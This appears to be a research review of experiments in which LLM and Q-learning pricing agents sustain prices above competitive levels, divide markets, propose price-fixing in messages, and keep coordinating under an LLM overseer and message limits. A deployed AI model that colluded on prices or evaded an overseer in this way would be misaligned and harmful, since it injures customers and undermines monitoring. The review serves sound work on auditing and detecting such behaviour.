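Under both prompts, prices in the last 50 periods were above the competitive level. With the undercutting prompt, they averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Each firm earned 28.6 per period, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.7 in a cartel. The profit prompt led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the cartel's.

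The remark about undercutting gave the agents no new information. Agents with the profit prompt answered yes all 20 times when Fish and colleagues asked whether a price below the competitor's would typically sell more. The two prompts therefore differed in emphasis, and a shop owner could easily write either one without thinking about competition law. Asking the model about collusion wouldn't help such an owner, because GPT-4 replied in October 2024 that it would not help sellers collude.

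The profit prompt also led to higher prices when demand varied randomly. When the two firms used different prompts, both charged more than the competitive price, but the firm with the undercutting prompt charged less than its rival and earned more. An owner who cares only about profit therefore can't count on the profit prompt being the better choice, because its advantage depends on the rival's prompt.

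In 2025, Fish and colleagues tried to make the agents care less about the future by telling them, in the undercutting prompt, that profit now is always better than profit later. The average price over 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as before. The agents may still have followed the instruction, because even fairly impatient firms can sustain the monopoly price in this duopoly, and the prompt didn't specify how much less later profit was worth. High prices may be harder to sustain when the two sides differ in patience, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports for agents based on DeepSeek-R1.

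### Do the agents fear a price war?

The agents' written plans suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. The plans from the 42 original markets contain 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mention a price war. About 60% of these came from agents with the profit prompt, and nearly all of them were about avoiding a price war.

A model's written reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether changing an agent's plans would change its prices. They returned each market to an earlier period, between 2 and 13, and replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence that either warned against price wars or recommended undercutting. They also erased the agent's other notes, then let it set the price again. The table shows how the new price differed from the original.

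| New plan | All markets | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

Each effect is just under a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Erasing the other notes could also have affected prices, but Fish and colleagues did this in both versions, so it can't explain why prices rose in one and fell in the other. The agents evidently act on the content of their plans.

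It is less clear that fear of price wars kept prices high in the original markets, where only one sentence in 370 mentioned price wars. Fish and colleagues note that the warning had less effect under the profit prompt, and suggest that those agents were already avoiding price wars without saying so. But those agents' prices were also higher to begin with, so they may have had less room to raise them.

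The agents also followed each other's prices slightly. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower, an agent with the profit prompt charged about 0.010 less in the next period, and one with the undercutting prompt charged about 0.002 less. Fish and colleagues see this as consistent with reward and punishment, but such a small average response would do little to deter a rival from undercutting.

### Newer models still price high

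In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, using only the profit prompt. Across 21 markets, the average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72. They describe both as about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, although the average is 70% of the way to the monopoly price.

Firms earned an average profit of 27.2 and a median of 29.2. Each would have earned 32.5 if both had charged 1.79 throughout, so in some markets the two firms must have charged different prices, changed them often or gone well above the monopoly price. GPT-5.2 clearly didn't compete prices down to 1.47, but it didn't collude perfectly either.

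In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the experiment with a model from another company, Gemini 3 Flash, and the profit-focused wording. Prices were again high, close to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues also report that Claude and Gemini models set prices above the competitive level, to varying degrees, in their 2025 benchmark.

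High prices in this kind of market therefore also occur with models other than GPT-4. The effect of the prompt's wording is less well established, because the two prompts were compared directly only with GPT-4.

### What the agent gets to see

Besides writing the prompt, a business decides what market data the model receives, how often it sets a price and in what form it answers. Bichler and colleagues varied these choices in the standard duopoly. In their starting version, the agent names one price each period after reading a full record of recent periods, including the rival's prices. A summarised history instead lists the agent's average sales and profit at each price it has tried. The table shows the price index for each version, based on five runs each.

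| Change to the starting version | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 |
| Agent chooses from 21 fixed prices | About 1 |
| Agent gives a probability for each of the 21 prices | About 1 |
| Rival's prices hidden | About half as high |
| History summarised | About half as high |
| Rival's prices hidden and history summarised | Lower still |
| Both, with probabilities and a decision every 50 periods | 0.13 |

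The information the agent received had a large effect on prices, while the form of the answer had little. Shortening the full record did not lower prices, so the drop doesn't come simply from giving the agent less to read. The runs varied widely, and Bichler and colleagues caution that the effect sizes are imprecise.

A summary by price removes the order of events, so an agent that reads it can't see that its own price cut came just before a rival's. That would make it hard to learn that undercutting provokes a response. The agents' notes fit this explanation. With full records and visible rival prices, agents discussed the rival in 96% to 99% of their notes, for example by mentioning price wars. With summaries and hidden rival prices, they did so in only 3% to 6%, and wrote mostly about which of their own prices had sold well.

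### When the cheapest seller gets every customer

Bichler and colleagues also tested a market with identical products. Unlike in the standard duopoly, the cheapest seller gets all 1,000 units of demand, and sellers tied for the lowest price share it. Each unit costs 0.10, and customers pay at most 0.36.

Two sellers that both charge 0.36 earn 130 each. If one cuts its price by 0.013, the smallest step on the list of 21 prices, it earns 247 for that period and the other earns nothing. Undercutting therefore raises profit by 90%, compared with about 22% in the standard duopoly. Undercutting by one step raises profit at any shared price above 0.126, so competition should bring prices down to between 0.10 and 0.126.

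Agents that had full records and could see rival prices still kept prices high. Customers received only 15% of the total gains from trade, which implies an average market price of about 0.32. When agents that had summaries and could not see the rival's prices competed with copies of themselves, customers received 95%, which implies a price of about 0.11. Bichler and colleagues ran two versions of these agents, one with the same profit-focused prompt as the agents that charged high prices. The same prompt can therefore lead to near-monopoly prices in one system and competitive prices in another.

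The market itself does not raise prices above the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues also ran it with every possible pairing of seven standard learning programs that are not language models. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. Most of these programs adjust their prices based on past profits, without reasoning about how a rival will respond.

LLM agents can also raise prices when their rival doesn't understand the situation. In one run, the rival was a simple rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a period without a sale. The agent began matching the rule's price in period 3. Both sold at the shared price, so the rule kept raising its price, and both reached 0.36 in period 21 and stayed there.

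LLM agents can keep prices high with more than two sellers. Over the last 100 periods, the market price averaged 0.26 with three agents that had full records and 0.36 with four, but these were single runs, so they can't show how the number of sellers affects prices. Two agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, reached 0.29 in another single run. They repeatedly undercut each other and then raised the price again.

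### Low bids and divided markets

Bidders in an auction can also avoid competing, which keeps the price they pay low. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth v to each. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to v and leave no profit. If both agents bid almost nothing, each would earn about v/2.

Changing one sentence in the prompt again changed the agents' profits. Agents reminded that lower bids mean higher profits when they win earned 0.115v each on average, which implies that the winner paid about 77% of the item's value. Agents reminded that higher bids are more likely to win earned 0.006v, which implies a payment of about 99%. Each version was run 12 times in March 2024. Prompt wording therefore affected results in a second kind of market, but with the same model.

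Firms can also avoid competing by each taking a different product or region. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) tested whether LLM agents do this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, and later extended the experiment to newer models such as GPT-4.1. Two firms each choose how much to make of two products, A and B. If the firms together supply Q units of a product, its price is 100 − Q/2. Firm 1 makes A for 40 per unit and B for 50, and firm 2's costs are the reverse. The agents can't communicate and aren't told that the market ends after 50 rounds.

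The one-round equilibrium and a perfect division of the market compare as follows:

| | Competition | Each firm sells only its cheaper product |
|---|---|---|
| Units of each product | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit per firm | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Consumers' gain, relative to competition | 1 | 0.67 |

In a typical run with GPT-4.1, the two firms divided the products completely, and consumers' gain was 73% of the competitive level. Neither firm returned to a product it had given up, although making 20 units of it against the rival's 60 would have earned an extra 200 in that round. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents understood that the rival would retaliate. But they didn't test this by forcing a firm to return, and the agents may have stopped considering a product that had earned them less.

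Some specialisation also makes sense because each firm can make one of the products at a lower cost. To reduce this advantage, Lin and colleagues ran a market with costs of 49 and 50, and the agents still divided it. But dividing the market doesn't always harm consumers. They are exactly as well off as under competition if a firm that is alone in its market makes 73.3 units. Many of the six models in the study divided the products, but only a few also restricted output enough to harm consumers. *Institutional AI* (2026) chose to replicate this market.

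### Sellers that can send messages

Sellers who can talk to one another don't have to infer a rival's intentions from its prices. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested the effect of this communication in a double auction with five sellers and five buyers, all LLM agents. Each lot of metal costs a seller $80 and is worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent is told only its own figure. An agent can trade one lot in each of 30 rounds. The program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks and sets the price halfway between them.

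In half of the sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The prompt didn't suggest what to write, but in one session a seller wrote to the others, "Patience in early hours can lead to stronger profits for all."

In ten GPT-4.1 sessions with messages, the average trade price was $90.52 (95% interval $88.06 to $92.87). In ten sessions without messages, it was $87.71 ($86.18 to $89.69). The intervals overlap, and a rough calculation puts the $2.81 difference just short of statistical significance. The sellers' asks give clearer evidence of coordination. With messages, asks stayed above $90 on average and became more alike over time, whereas without messages they were not above $90 on average after the first ten rounds.

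Despite higher prices with messages, the sellers' combined profit averaged $451 per session, compared with $613 without messages, although this difference is also uncertain. Dividing profit by the average margin gives an estimated 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. The sellers seem to have lost trades by holding out for higher prices, as GPT-5.4 did in the double auction of Struski and colleagues.

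Agrawal and colleagues treat any price above $90 as higher than the competitive price. This benchmark is questionable because, with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100, and $90 is only the price that splits the gains equally. Sellers could reach $92 by bargaining harder, without any agreement among themselves. Comparing sessions with and without messages is therefore more informative than measuring how far prices are from $90.

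### How the study scored collusion

Since prices alone can't show intent, Agrawal and colleagues also scored the sellers' reasoning. In every round, GPT-4.1-mini rated each seller's private plans and notes from 1 (no coordination with other sellers) to 4 (high coordination). The researchers withheld the sellers' messages from it to see how much intent was visible in the reasoning alone. Sellers with a message channel scored much higher than those without one.

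When the judge rated 500 rounds ten times each, its ratings were consistent, with an agreement of 0.95 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But a judge can make the same mistake every time, and Agrawal and colleagues didn't compare its ratings with those of people. Sellers with a message channel also had more to write about, since their plans could refer to messages they had received. Part of the difference in scores may therefore come from these references rather than from a stronger effect on what the sellers did.

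The choice of model seemed to matter too. In sessions with both GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as buyers, GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and sold at higher average prices ($91.44 compared with $88.63), but the intervals also overlap here.

### Pressure from a boss and an overseer

Agrawal and colleagues then added two kinds of pressure to the sessions with messages. In one version, the company's chief executive told the seller in a note that inventory was limited and that management was tracking the average price of the seller's trades. The chief executive threatened to decommission the seller if its profit margins were too low. In another version, sellers learned that an overseer was reading their messages and that they would lose their trading licence if they colluded. If the overseer, another LLM, gave the messages its highest collusion score, the program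 limited all later messages to five characters.

| Sellers with messages | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Both | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The last column again shows profit divided by the average margin. The price changes here are much larger than the effect of messages, and the intervals for the overseer and the chief executive don't overlap with the interval for sessions without pressure.

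The chief executive's note raised coordination scores from the first round, but it would probably have raised prices even without any coordination. It defined success as the average price of completed trades, so a seller could score better by making a few expensive trades than by making many profitable ones at lower prices, and the sellers roughly followed the first strategy. To tell whether sellers were colluding or just following the note, researchers would need to send the same note to sellers that can't exchange messages.

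The overseer lowered prices to slightly below those in the sessions without messages. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate under the five-character limit, for example by sending "wait". The experiment can't show whether the warning, the threat to the licence or the message limit had the greatest effect, because sellers could face all three in the same session. When the chief executive's note was also present, the overseer made almost no difference to prices.

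### Weaker evidence of open price-fixing

A forum post, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, describes more blatant behaviour in auctions with three buyers and three sellers. The agents could message one another, and sellers used the messages to propose minimum prices and take turns winning the best trades. A separate model, OpenAI's o3, used the records to give each agent an "illegality score" out of 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with 36% for Claude Opus 4 and 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

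The quoted messages leave little doubt that models from several companies proposed fixing prices without being asked to. The percentages deserve less weight because the judge, o3, was also one of the models tested, and because the post doesn't report how many games each model played, which makes it unclear how precise the rates are. The post also gives no competitive price for comparison, so it can't show whether the schemes raised prices.

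The score also combines different kinds of behaviour. Claude Opus 4 received 9 out of 10 in one game for repeatedly agreeing on a bid and an ask with a buyer. This may have been unfair to the other traders, but ordinary bargaining also ends in an agreement between a buyer and a seller. The prompt may have encouraged the agents to ignore the law, because it told them they were only an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks.

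Price-fixing has also appeared in a longer business simulation. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 by Andon Labs, which runs Vending-Bench, a test where a model manages a simulated vending machine business. According to Fish and colleagues, the models colluded by communicating in ways other than through prices. This is an example of open coordination by a newer model, but Fish and colleagues cite no prices from the experiment, so it doesn't provide an estimate of what the collusion cost customers.

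The effect of communication on prices has more support from controlled comparisons. Agrawal and colleagues note that Wu and others also found higher prices in 2024 when competing LLM sellers could talk. But both experiments used models that are now at least a year old, and neither shows how much communication would raise prices among newer models, which can already keep prices high without it.

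## Do differences in what competitors know, or in their models, make collusion harder?

In most pricing experiments, the LLM sellers are copies of one model with the same goal and the same data, whereas real competitors often differ in all three. These differences matter for collusion because the threat of retaliation deters undercutting only if the rival notices the price cut, cares about future profits and is likely to respond.

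### Cheating that nobody notices

Suppose a firm that undercuts a cartel gets caught with probability d, and its rival then returns to the competitive price for good. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* shows that the cartel holds only if each firm's discount factor is at least

(D − C)/(D − C + d(C − N)).

As before, D is the profit from undercutting (here 80), C the profit from colluding (50) and N the competitive profit (30). The patience threshold for collusion is then 0.6 if the rival detects every price cut, 0.75 if it detects half of them and 0.94 if it detects one in ten. If it never detects them, collusion can't be sustained at any level of patience.

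This formula leaves out false alarms, which are central to a 1984 model by Edward Green and Robert Porter. Firms in their model see the market price but not how much their rivals produce, so a low price can mean either that someone cheated or that demand was weak. The firms start a price war whenever the price falls below a trigger price. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms have to fight these wars anyway, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished. With enough noise, collusion is no longer worthwhile.

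Two informed traders in the Kyle market have the same problem, because each can see the price but not the other's order. When the asset's value is one standard deviation above average, a trader that breaks a cartel buys about 0.27s more than it should, where s is the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders. If its partner treated any order flow above the midpoint between the levels expected with and without cheating as a sign of cheating, it would catch 55% of such cheats and raise a false alarm in 45% of honest periods. Less noise trading wouldn't help, because informed traders reduce their orders in proportion to the noise, so the extra order would be just as hard to detect.

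### Q-learners that share a secret

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) had several Q-learners trade on private information in a modified Kyle market. These programs learn only from their own profits. Unlike language models, they don't read prompts or reason about their rivals.

In each period, all traders observe the exact value of a new asset. Each trader keeps a table that rates every order size in every situation, defined by the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value. After each trade, the trader updates one rating to a weighted average of the old rating and the latest result, which includes the profit just made and the best rating available in the next situation. The trader usually picks the order size with the highest rating but sometimes tries a random one, less often over time.

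The market also includes investors who ignore news and sell when the price rises above the asset's long-run value. The market maker tries both to quote accurate prices and to avoid holding a large position. When there are many of these investors, the price depends more on balancing purchases and sales and less on what the orders reveal about the asset. Informed traders can then profit even when their orders are large compared with the noise, and how much they traded is easier to infer from the price.

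### Threats that emerge from a table

Dou and colleagues explain how the Q-learners developed something close to Green and Porter's price trigger when noise was low and there were many of these investors.

At first, the traders place many random orders. Large orders earn the most against random rivals, so they get high ratings. As random orders become rarer, all the traders start choosing large ones. Prices then respond strongly to the asset's value, which lowers profits and the ratings of large orders. Occasional experiments show that small orders do better after periods when the price moved only moderately. Once all the traders order less after such periods, the price again moves moderately, so they keep placing small orders.

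After a strong price movement, large orders still have the highest rating, so all the programs trade aggressively for a while. In effect, this punishes a program that orders too much, because its order moves the price and sets off aggressive trading by its rivals, even though the punishment is unintended.

The pattern fails when prices reveal too little about what the other traders did, either because there is too much noise or because there are so few uninformed investors that traders must keep their orders small to avoid revealing their information. An earlier version of the paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), describes the two conditions the pattern needs as limited price efficiency and limited information asymmetry. Limited price efficiency is compatible with the need for informative prices, because a market maker that prices orders as efficiently as the one in Kyle's model forces informed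 traders to hide among the noise, which also hides them from one another.

### Restraint learned from bad luck

Where threats failed, the traders often held back anyway because a learning bias made them stop placing large orders after unlucky losses.

Suppose a trader rates a large order at 10 and a small one at 8, and gives each new result a weight of 15% when updating a rating. The large order does earn 10 on average, but noise makes each result either −30 or 50. If we ignore future periods, one loss lowers the large order's rating to 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 30 = 4. The trader then switches to the small order, so the large order's rating stays at 4. A gain would instead raise the rating to 16, but the trader would keep placing large orders, and later results would correct the overestimate. The errors that last therefore tend to be underestimates.

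Noise affects large orders most, so the traders abandon them too often. A single trader with this bias would lose profit to its rivals, but when all the traders have it, they benefit from the smaller price movements. Dou and colleagues therefore link the effect to traders using similar algorithms, and note that it is stronger when no trader tries to gain an advantage with a better one. A more capable rival could exploit the others by trading more.

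The two mechanisms respond differently to changes in the market:

| Change | Collusion through threats | Collusion through learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer informed traders | Increases | Increases |
| Less noise trading | Increases | Decreases |
| More weight on future profits | Increases | Hardly changes |

Both have similar effects on other investors. Higher profits for the informed traders went with lower liquidity, less informative prices and larger pricing errors. The original Kyle market shows why, since two traders in a cartel together order only as much as a lone trader would. Less of their information then reaches the price, and each unit ordered moves the price more. Collusion through threats also limits itself, because it relies on informative prices but makes them less informative.

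The learning bias involves no enforcement, so it isn't collusion in the strict sense. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that it may not count under Calvano and his co-authors' definition, but they include it because it has much the same effect on the market. Brown (2025) objects to the word altogether in a Bloomberg column, *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, arguing that collusion means a secret agreement and that Dou and colleagues' abstract rules out any agreement or intent. A later audit of Q-learning traders tested more directly whether they enforce restraint.

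Neither mechanism has a confirmed counterpart in language models. Tran and Yu's prompted agents never earned significantly more than the competitive profit in the Kyle market. A prompted agent has no table of ratings that one bad result could distort, although its notes to itself might preserve a similar overreaction.

### When a cartel earns less than its competitors would

Uncertainty about noise trading can also make collusion unprofitable, even for traders who could coordinate perfectly. Banerjee and Malikov (2025), in *Competition and Collusion Among Strategic Traders Who Face Uncertainty*, study two informed traders who don't know whether noise trading is heavy or light. The market maker does know, so when noise trading is light, it can tell that most of the order flow is informed and moves the price sharply. The traders must base their orders on the average price impact, which rises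 as the gap between heavy and light noise trading widens.

Both a cartel and a pair of competitors trade less as this uncertainty grows, but the cartel cuts back more because it accounts for how each extra unit worsens the price for both members. The market maker expects these smaller orders. When noise is light, even small informed orders stand out, so the market maker makes the price respond more to each unit, and the cartel cuts back again. If one state has no noise at all, the cartel stops trading. Competitors continue because each ignores the harm its orders do to the other. The cartel would earn more if it could commit to trading as much as competitors do, but the market maker knows that the cartel would be tempted to order less.

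For perfectly informed traders, Banerjee and Malikov's formulas show that the cartel's 6% advantage in the ordinary Kyle market disappears when the variance of noise trading is about five times as high in the heavy state as in the light one. They also show that this ratio must be about 300 for a single competitor to earn more than the whole cartel. With enough informed traders, collusion pays again at any given level of uncertainty, because competition among many traders eliminates their profits.

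Banerjee and Malikov conclude that high profits alone can't prove collusion, and that small orders may be a sensible response to uncertainty. They suggest that this could affect simulations like those of Dou and colleagues, since learning programs start out knowing little about their market. But the traders in Banerjee and Malikov's model know the odds of each state and play an equilibrium, while the Q-learners in Dou and colleagues' simulations learn by trial and error in a market where the level of noise stays the same. Uncertainty is therefore only a possible explanation for the Q-learners' profits.

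Uncertainty can also weaken competition. HEC Paris describes simulations in which greater uncertainty about an asset's value or the demand for it made it harder for trading bots to learn whether undercutting was profitable. Spreads widened as a result.

### Unequal patience

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tests how such differences affect LLM sellers in the standard duopoly. The sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter open model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. Their prompt included a discount factor of 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for impatient ones. Each version had ten runs, and a run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

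| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive price | Price index | Rounds to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 0.73 | 195 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 0.32 | 141 |
| Two impatient | 1.47 | 0% | 0 | 159 |
| Two patient, one can't see rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.23 | 151 |
| Two patient, 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% | 0.67 | 458 |

An impatient seller has no reason to give up profit now to avoid a price war later. In a sample run with unequal patience, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. Under the demand formula, the patient seller earns 26.3 and the impatient one 29.7, compared with 22.3 under competition.

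These prices don't require a threat. If one firm charges 1.65, the other's most profitable price in a single round is about 1.55, which is above the competitive price of 1.47. A patient firm can therefore raise its rival's price just by keeping its own high, and still earn more than it would under competition.

The researchers conclude that the difference in patience disrupts collusion. However, the mixed pair's average price of 1.62 is close to 1.64, the midpoint between the prices when both sellers are patient and when both are impatient. The effect may therefore come from lower patience overall rather than from the difference between sellers. Separating the two explanations would require testing two sellers with the same intermediate discount factor.

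### Unequal data

Hiding the rival's prices from one of two patient sellers reduced prices even more. In a sample run, the seller without this data settled at 1.60 and didn't respond when its rival tried a higher price. The rival then undercut it, saw no response and stayed at 1.55. This fits the theory that a firm risks little retaliation from a rival that can't detect a price cut.

The missing prices made undercutting harder to recognise, but the seller without them could still have noticed it from its own sales. Demand in this market isn't random, so if a seller's sales change while its own price stays the same, the rival must be the cause. For example, if both sellers charge 1.80 and one cuts to 1.65, the other loses a quarter of its sales.

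The experiment didn't test a market where both sellers were unable to see each other's prices, so it can't show whether the inequality in information itself matters. In Bichler and colleagues' experiment, neither seller had this data, and the price index also fell by about half. Giving both firms less information may therefore reduce collusion as much as giving them unequal information.

In a smaller test with GPT-5-mini, with five runs per version, two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, 57% above the competitive price and well above the monopoly price of 1.92. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with unequal patience and 42% above it with unequal data. Customers paid less in these two versions, but the sellers probably earned more because prices were closer to the monopoly price, which a cartel would choose. If both sellers charged the average price, each would earn about 24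 when they were alike, 33 with unequal patience and 32 with unequal data.

### More sellers

With more sellers, an undercutter can take customers from more rivals. Under the demand formula, this raises the discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price from about 0.39 with two sellers to about 0.56 with four. The sellers' discount factor was 0.95, so in theory they could still have colluded. They were therefore more likely hindered by difficulty coordinating than by a lack of incentive.

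*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But all three figures use the competitive price for two sellers. The table shows them recalculated with the competitive price that the same demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Observed price | Above competitive price | Price index | Rounds to convergence |
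|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 0.73 | 195 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 | 208 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 0.42 | 542 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | 0.26 | Never |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price on average, and four charged the same percentage above the competitive price as two did. A fourth and fifth seller made coordination slower and less complete, but prices stayed clearly above the competitive level even with five. The observed price for the group of five is the lowest one charged in the final round, so the average was probably higher. The convergence test also becomes stricter as sellers are added, because every pair of prices must stay within 5%.

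### A rival that works differently

When one of the two sellers was a Q-learner, prices never converged. The researchers first trained the Q-learner against another Q-learner, then paired it with a patient LLM seller for 1,000 rounds. The lower of the two final prices averaged 1.51 when the Q-learner's table was frozen and 1.58 when the table kept updating.

In the sample runs, the LLM seller held its price steady and wrote that this would encourage cooperation. The Q-learner kept jumping between prices, following its table, and the LLM seller eventually lowered its own price to remain competitive. A Q-learner can't interpret a steady price as an invitation to cooperate. It can only learn over many rounds that responding to it is profitable, and 1,000 rounds is little time for a program that counted as trained only after its choices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. The result shows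 that mismatched programs don't coordinate quickly, but it doesn't rule out that they would with more time.

Evidence from real markets also suggests that collusion is easier when all competitors use pricing software. Assad and others, cited in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studied German petrol stations and found that margins in local duopolies rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

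Differences in model size slowed collusion but had little effect on prices. A 32-billion-parameter seller and a 14-billion-parameter one reached a slightly lower price than two large ones and took more than twice as long. In the sample run, the larger model held its price fairly steady at first, while the smaller one experimented and gradually followed it. The larger model then charged about 1.75 and the smaller one about 1.80, so by the demand formula they earned about 34 and 30 respectively. The researchers argue that such leader and follower roles can stabilise collusion. Their results show that collusion survived a difference in size, but given the lower price and slower convergence, they don't show that the difference strengthened it.

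### Who raises the price and who profits

The two sizes of model came from the same family and had similar training. *Who Leads and Who Collects* instead mixed cheap models from four companies (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), with reasoning set to the minimum. In each run, four firms set prices for 200 rounds, and each combination of models had 20 runs. The table shows results from the last 50 rounds for eight of the 11 combinations.

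| Firms | Average price | Profit index | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

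Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Across all runs, the average profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, and chance could explain the difference. Only the combination of all four models fell clearly below the single-model average.

Gemini raised prices the most. It always opened at 3.00, compared with 2.50 for Claude, and most price cuts happened in the first 30 rounds. After that, Gemini and Claude rarely changed their prices, so a high opening price tended to lead to a high final price. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half the competitive profit.

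Gemini gained less from the high prices than Claude or DeepSeek did. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and DeepSeek earned about a fifth more. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Firms with lower prices kept their advantage because their higher-priced rivals seldom cut prices in response. After round 30, Gemini cut its price following only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude following 18%. The high prices therefore seem to depend more on inertia than on the threat of retaliation.

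GPT kept adjusting its price towards its rivals' prices, and their responses kept prices changing. Prices stabilized in 11 of the 100 runs with GPT and 102 of the 120 without it. The Q-learner had much the same effect in the duopoly.

The two studies therefore agree that prices can stay high when models differ, and that one erratic participant can prevent prices from settling. In both, the firm with the slightly lower price earned more, whether or not it had led. The larger model in the duopoly led at first and then earned more by undercutting its follower. Gemini also led, but it usually didn't undercut the firms that followed it, and it earned less than they did.

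The number of sellers also mattered less than the choice of model. With four copies of the same model, the price index was 0.42 for the DeepSeek-R1-based model, 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.24 for DeepSeek Flash. The DeepSeek-R1-based result comes from a separate study with different prompts and run lengths, but Claude and DeepSeek Flash played under identical conditions.

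## How can real collusion be told from prices that only look collusive?

High prices show that customers pay more than they would under competition, but they don't show why. Collusion in the strict sense requires enforcement, so researchers need to know how a firm would react if a rival cut its price, even in a market where no firm does.

### One rule, two opposite readings

Tran and Yu summarise outcomes in the Kyle market with a collusion index, which works like the price index but uses the traders' total intensity. It is 0 at the competitive total and 1 at the cartel's total.

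With two informed traders and a fixed pricing rule, the competitive total is 1.414s and the cartel total is 1.061s, where s is the volume of noise trading. Suppose both traders always order exactly the asset's value. Their total intensity is then 2 in every market, and the index is

(2 − 1.414s) / (1.061s − 1.414s) = 4(1 − 1.414/s).

The traders follow the same rule in both markets, but the index is −1.66 at s = 1, which looks like fierce competition, and 1.17 at s = 2, which is slightly beyond a full cartel. Their expected profits are just as misleading. Each trader earns 24% of the competitive profit at s = 1 and 112% at s = 2, and the latter is almost exactly what a cartel member would earn.

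Traders who adapt to their market wouldn't produce this swing. Suppose noise trading doubles, every trader doubles its orders, and the price impact halves. Prices then stay the same and all profits double. The index for any given equilibrium, competitive or collusive, therefore doesn't depend on the volume of noise. An index that changes with the noise suggests that the traders are following a fixed rule.

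In the pricing duopoly, researchers can change the currency instead. If one old unit of money becomes ten new ones, equilibrium prices should rise tenfold and the price index should stay the same. An agent that always charges its cost plus 0.50 is close to the competitive markup of 0.47 in the original currency. In the new currency, the competitive markup is 4.73, so the agent's index falls from 0.06 to −0.94.

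### Copying the market and forcing a price cut

Tran and Yu's audit, published in October 2026, measures how a rival responds to cheating. They copy a running market, including the agents' histories, their notes and the random draws still to come. In the copy, they force one agent to cheat for one period, by cutting its price or trading more aggressively. Both versions then continue, and any later difference in the rival's behaviour comes from the forced move, apart from some randomness in the models' replies.

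For example, suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the program makes one of them charge 1.63 in the copy. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has fully matched the cut, so its response is 1. If it charges 1.81 in both, its response is 0.

A firm that cares only about current profit also lowers its price somewhat when its rival does, so a response above 0 doesn't prove punishment. In this duopoly, such a firm lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit its rival cuts, so Tran and Yu look for a larger response. They also check whether the firm that made the cut profited from it. In the trading market, the comparison is with a rival that doesn't change its trading.

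They add three checks to this test. The first uses placebos, which are agents that have no means of colluding or no reason to, such as a lone trader or one told that only the current period counts. If placebos produce the same result, collusion can't be the explanation. The second changes the scale, as in the two examples above, to reveal whether agents are following fixed rules. The third runs the test on agents known to punish, which shows whether it can detect punishment.

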